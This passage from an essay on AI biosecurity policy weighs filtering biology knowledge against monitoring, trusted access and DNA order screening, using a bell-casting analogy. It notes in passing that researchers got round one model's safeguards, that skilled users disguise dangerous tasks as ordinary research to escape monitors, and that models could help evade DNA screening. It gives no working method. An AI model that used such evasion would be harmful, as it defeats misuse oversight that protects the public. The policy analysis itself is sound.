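A threshold is meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and the harm is the same whether a person got the hazardous step or the ordinary steps from the model. If a hundred people have the hazardous step and only ten can do the rest, a model that teaches the other ninety the ordinary steps raises the number who can cause the harm from ten to a hundred, without revealing anything secret.

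The case is strongest for open-weight models because nobody can recall them, whereas the developer of a closed model can still control who has access. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, users temporarily lost access to the model. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic later restored Fable 5 widely but returned Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations, with government approval.

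The number of holders can also grow after a developer releases the weights. If the number of beginner holders doubled, the same filtered model would add about twice as many successes.

### The case against counting it

The remaining steps are ordinary science, and nearly everyone who asks about them has a good reason. Suppose bells were dangerous, and 100,000 metalworkers used the same model for taps, statues and engine parts. Removing everything about moulds and melting would prevent up to 18 successful bells, the number the filtered model added in the earlier example, but would deprive about 5,500 honest metalworkers of help for each bell prevented. That could be worthwhile if a single bell would kill thousands of people, but not if bells were a minor nuisance.

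Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows how much ordinary biology work safeguards can block. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that a better classifier reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. So two months after launch, Anthropic was willing to answer most of the requests it had first blocked. Even after the change, the company said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology.

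Broad filtering would be worse than Fable 5's classifier in one respect. When the classifier blocks a question, the user still gets an answer from another good model, and Anthropic can adjust the classifier in weeks. A model trained without ordinary biology couldn't answer the question, and restoring the knowledge would require further training.

Another objection is that people can get the same help elsewhere. Textbooks explain the ordinary steps, and Anthropic describes significant uplift as giving someone capabilities they could not find anywhere else. But the objection is weaker under the fixed baselines in the two companies' policies. In 2021, nobody could show a language model a photograph of a failed experiment and discuss the likely cause. Other models can offer that kind of help today, but a fixed baseline leaves them out of the comparison.

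Another objection is practical. If any useful help with laboratory work counted, every model that was good at biology would exceed the threshold, which would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Testers could avoid this by giving participants the missing step and measuring how many more of them finished with the model than without it, instead of measuring only how well the model explained ordinary techniques. A model can be very knowledgeable and still make little difference to beginners' practical work, as the Boston laboratory trial found for the models of 2025.

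These objections are stronger against removing the ordinary steps than against counting the help as a risk. A developer can include people who already have the hazardous step in its risk assessment, leave ordinary biology in the model, and use the result to decide whether to release the weights or keep the model behind a monitored service. A small measured uplift for these people is good evidence for release. If the uplift is large, the developer could filter more of the neighbouring science, but that often has serious drawbacks, and there are other options, such as the monitored service.

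### What official bodies have concluded

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, considered whether to restrict open-weight models. It concluded that the evidence on their marginal risks and benefits was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models' capabilities, limitations and information content, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if necessary.

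A filter changes what information a model contains, so a government that looked mainly for hazardous facts might find a filtered model reassuring. Assessing how much the model helps someone who already has the hazardous step would require a different kind of evidence about what the model can do.

Later official statements and actions address the question less directly. In its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, the US Intelligence Community warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats and judges that several states probably have active weapons programmes. This is evidence that capable malicious actors exist, but it doesn't show that open-weight models help them. The US government has also become involved in decisions about particular closed models, both in the restoration of Mythos 5 and in a biology access programme that Anthropic's *Made with Fable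 5.1* describes as a partnership with the government. These arrangements don't settle the question the NTIA left open, because a government can't use them to control a model that people have already downloaded.

### Trusted access

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a database of the removed knowledge for trusted users. It would do nothing about malicious people who already have the hazardous step, because they don't need the database. To protect against them, the provider of a closed model would also have to restrict help with the ordinary steps.

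Anthropic now does something like this with its most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company provides that model to vetted organisations, and that life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a verification programme. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* acknowledges a drawback, which is that biology and chemistry researchers on its plans for scientists are for now limited to the less capable Opus models. A malicious person who already has the hazardous step might also pass the checks if they work at a respectable institution.

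None of this works for an open-weight model. A developer could release a filtered model openly and keep the database closed, but people who already have the hazardous step would still have all the help they wanted.

### Monitoring

The provider of a closed model can check users' requests for signs of misuse. In 2024, Anthropic published a plan to combine classifiers that act during a conversation with slower monitoring afterwards. For the monitoring, a simple model scans the text and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.

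People who already have the hazardous step are hard to detect by monitoring their questions, because they don't need to ask about it. Someone who has the alloy recipe asks only about damp moulds and uneven pouring, as any metalworker might. Anthropic warns that sophisticated users already know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Those who paste the hazardous step into the prompt to get more specific advice are easier to catch, so monitoring may at least force careful users to accept vaguer help.

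False alarms are a further problem. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of malicious users who already have the hazardous step and 1% of honest users. If there were ten such malicious users among a million, it would flag nine of them and about 10,000 honest users. Human reviewers would need other information, such as a pattern over many conversations, to tell the two groups apart.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers, but someone who already has the hazardous step can avoid this monitoring by downloading the model and running it on their own computer.

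### Screening orders for physical materials

Suppliers can check what customers order and who the customers are. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and refuse any that match. This check works equally well whether the buyer used an open-weight model, a closed model or a library book, so it is the most useful of the three safeguards against holders who have downloaded a model.

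However, a model might help people evade DNA screening. Anthropic includes such evasion in its automated tests for CB-1. A filter could remove some of the knowledge needed for it, so filtering and screening can support each other.

Screening also works only if the procedure needs something suppliers can recognise as unusual and buyers can't go to a supplier that doesn't check. Many of the remaining steps use common materials with thousands of legitimate buyers. A supplier might question an order for a furnace large enough to cast a church bell, but would have no reason to question an order for clay.
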